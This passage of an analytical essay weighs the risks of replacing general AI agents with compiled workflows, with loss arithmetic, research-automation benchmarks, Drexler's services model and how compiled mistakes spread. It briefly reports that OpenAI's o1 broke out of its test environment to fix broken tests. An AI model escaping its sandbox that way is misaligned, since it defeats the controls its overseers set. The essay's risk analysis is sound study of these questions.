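| Average loss per mistake | $50 | $1,000 |
| Expected loss per day | $47.50 | $1,000 |

The agent handles 5% of the runs but accounts for about 95% of the expected loss. It also has most of the permissions and gets every case that the guards flag as new. A report that fixed code handles 95% of the shop's refunds would be true but would give a poor idea of the risk.

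The conclusion doesn't depend on these exact figures. With 5% exceptions, there are 19 ordinary runs for every exception, so the agent accounts for more than half of the expected loss whenever the average exception has more than 19 times the expected loss of an ordinary run. In the example, the ratio is 400.

Compiling some of the exceptions may not help much either. Suppose 40 of the 50 are mild, with an average loss of $100 per mistake, and the other ten are severe, with an average loss of $4,600. If the shop writes a workflow for the mild ones, the agent's runs fall by 80%, but its expected loss falls by only 8%. Firms will often compile the mild exceptions first because they are more common and easier to describe.

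The 95% figure shows where the risk is but doesn't measure how much of it the agent causes. A person handling the same 50 cases would also make expensive mistakes, perhaps more of them. Malik's published figures don't separate mistakes by type of run, so they can't show whether risk is as concentrated in real exceptions as it is in these.

### Research does not settle

Some work consists mostly of exceptions. AI researchers have little reason to repeat an experiment once they know the result, except to check it. They can automate routine steps, such as starting a training run or plotting its results, but each result changes what is worth trying next. Software development is similar, because fixing a bug removes that task and each new feature changes the program that the next one has to fit. New models from AI research can also change which tasks other firms should compile into fixed policies.

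*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems make these choices on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, an AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time. At least two of the 24 recruited experts worked on each problem, and the best expert attempt is the baseline for that problem.

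The score is a compute multiplier, so a model that reaches the expert's result with half as much experimental computing scores 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match an expert who used 40. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which corresponds to roughly 35 down to 9 hours. An attempt by the model cost about a thirtieth as much as an average attempt by an expert.

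Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. But Sherburn found no acceleration in the models' final scores, which doubled every 14.6 months. These results can both be true if extra computing adds little to a score near the end of an attempt, because a slightly better score is then equivalent to a lot of extra computing. The three-month figure is useful for forecasting how much a lab can do with its computing, but it doesn't mean that research results are improving at that rate.

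These results support Drexler's second step, that AI will speed up its own development. They also fit Branwen's claim that choosing actions is a large part of learning well. The benchmark divides research into two services, one that chooses experiments and one that writes the code. But Sherburn separated them to measure the first, so the results don't show whether two services work better than one agent that does both.

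In *TasteVal*, someone has already chosen the research problem. There is weaker evidence that AI can make that choice well. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with work that researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. The test scores proposals by how closely they resemble what people did, so an excellent idea that nobody pursued in 2026 would score badly.

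Judgements of this kind are also hard to score. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, a model predicts which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers only 77% of the time. The benchmark has only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on a model's score can be about ten points either way. A system that chose research problems well would probably have to be general, since a fixed rule would soon be choosing among outdated problems.

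Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating all AI research would not be enough to produce superintelligence. One reason for caution is that every *TasteVal* problem comes with a score, and progress may be slower where nobody can score the results. Automated AI research would keep general agents in use whether or not it led to superintelligence.

### Fewer chances for surprises

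Narrowing reduces the number of times a general agent can do something unexpected. If the chance of a dangerous surprise is p per run, the chance of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance of a surprise in a single run, is one in 10,000, a firm with 1,000 agent runs a day has a 9.5% chance of at least one surprise each day. If it cuts those runs to 50, the chance falls to 0.5%.

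The remaining runs are the exceptions, though, not a random sample. If an exception is 20 times as likely as an ordinary case to cause a surprise, the 50 exceptions accounted for slightly more than half of the risk from the start, so moving the other 950 cases to a workflow removes slightly less than half.

The risk might be worse when a workflow hits an exception and has to call for an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions that OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests, which are the sort of problem that leads to such a call. A single case can't establish how often this happens.

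Another reason for optimism is Drexler's argument that optimising a system for a bounded task removes whatever doesn't help with that task. He writes that well-optimised components would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination". This describes how development should work, but experiments on distilled and pruned models give reason to doubt that it always does. Distilled models picked up traits unrelated to their training task, and pruned networks quickly relearned skills they had lost.

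### Money and computing move elsewhere

Narrowing a firm's routine work doesn't directly slow the development of more capable models, and could even speed it up. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 a month on agents and narrowing saves 70% of that, about the reduction Malik reports per incident. If the firm spends the $70,000 on agent work it couldn't afford before, it uses general agents as much as ever. Most of that use is now for new tasks and exceptions, which are probably riskier than the routine work they replaced.

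The same applies to computing power. Chips that no longer serve routine requests can train new models or run experiments. If *TasteVal*'s multiplier of 2.3 held for a lab's own research, 100 hours of freed computing time directed by Opus 5.5 would achieve as much as 230 hours directed by a human expert. We don't know how much of the savings will go to these uses, since a firm could also pay them out to its shareholders.

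Drexler acknowledges that services that can build any AI system can also build an AGI agent, and he thinks someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. People could also deliberately use services to do harm, and connected services could start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He hopes that powerful services will come before AGI agents and help people prepare defences.

That requires powerful services to arrive long enough before dangerous agents to be useful. Such a delay seemed more plausible when building an AGI agent appeared to need a conceptual breakthrough that services did not. One model can now power both an ordinary service and an agent that plans for itself, so there is less reason to expect a long delay.

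### One mistake, many copies

An agent that works through each case afresh makes scattered mistakes. If it gets 1% of cases wrong at random, a firm with 1,000 cases a day will have about ten wrong results a day. An agent that writes a workflow might have a 1% chance of building in a mistake that affects every case. The average across firms is the same, but one firm in a hundred would have 1,000 wrong results a day and the rest would have none. If that firm took 30 days to notice, it would have 30,000 results to correct.

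A firm with many workflows should expect some of them to be faulty. If each of 500 workflows has an independent 1% chance of containing a mistake, five will be faulty on average, and the chance that none are is less than 1%. The mistakes may not be independent, though. If one model wrote all the workflows and misreads a common accounting term, every workflow that uses the term could be wrong in the same way.

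Sabouri and colleagues' coding agent copied a mistaken shortcut into its written instructions, and the mistake spread to later runs, although the compiled program avoided it. This happened with only one template, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

Compiled mistakes can also outlast the model that made them. When a firm moves its agent to a better model, the agent may stop making some of its old mistakes, but a workflow written by the old model stays the same until someone rewrites it. García-Carrasco and colleagues' compiler could rewrite it for a few cents, but the new version would need checking again and might contain new mistakes. It would take less work to have each new model read the old workflows and report anything that looks wrong, without changing them.

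Regular spot checks limit the damage. Suppose a workflow runs v times a day and gets a small fraction f of cases wrong, and the owner checks m random results a day. The checks find about mf wrong results a day, so the first takes about 1/(mf) days to appear. In that time the workflow produces about

vf × 1/(mf) = v/m

wrong results. With 1,000 runs and 20 checks a day, that is about 50, whether the mistake affects one case in a thousand or one in two hundred. The rarer mistake does its damage more slowly, but also takes longer to find. All this assumes that the checker recognises a wrong result on sight, so the model that wrote the workflow is a poor choice for the job.
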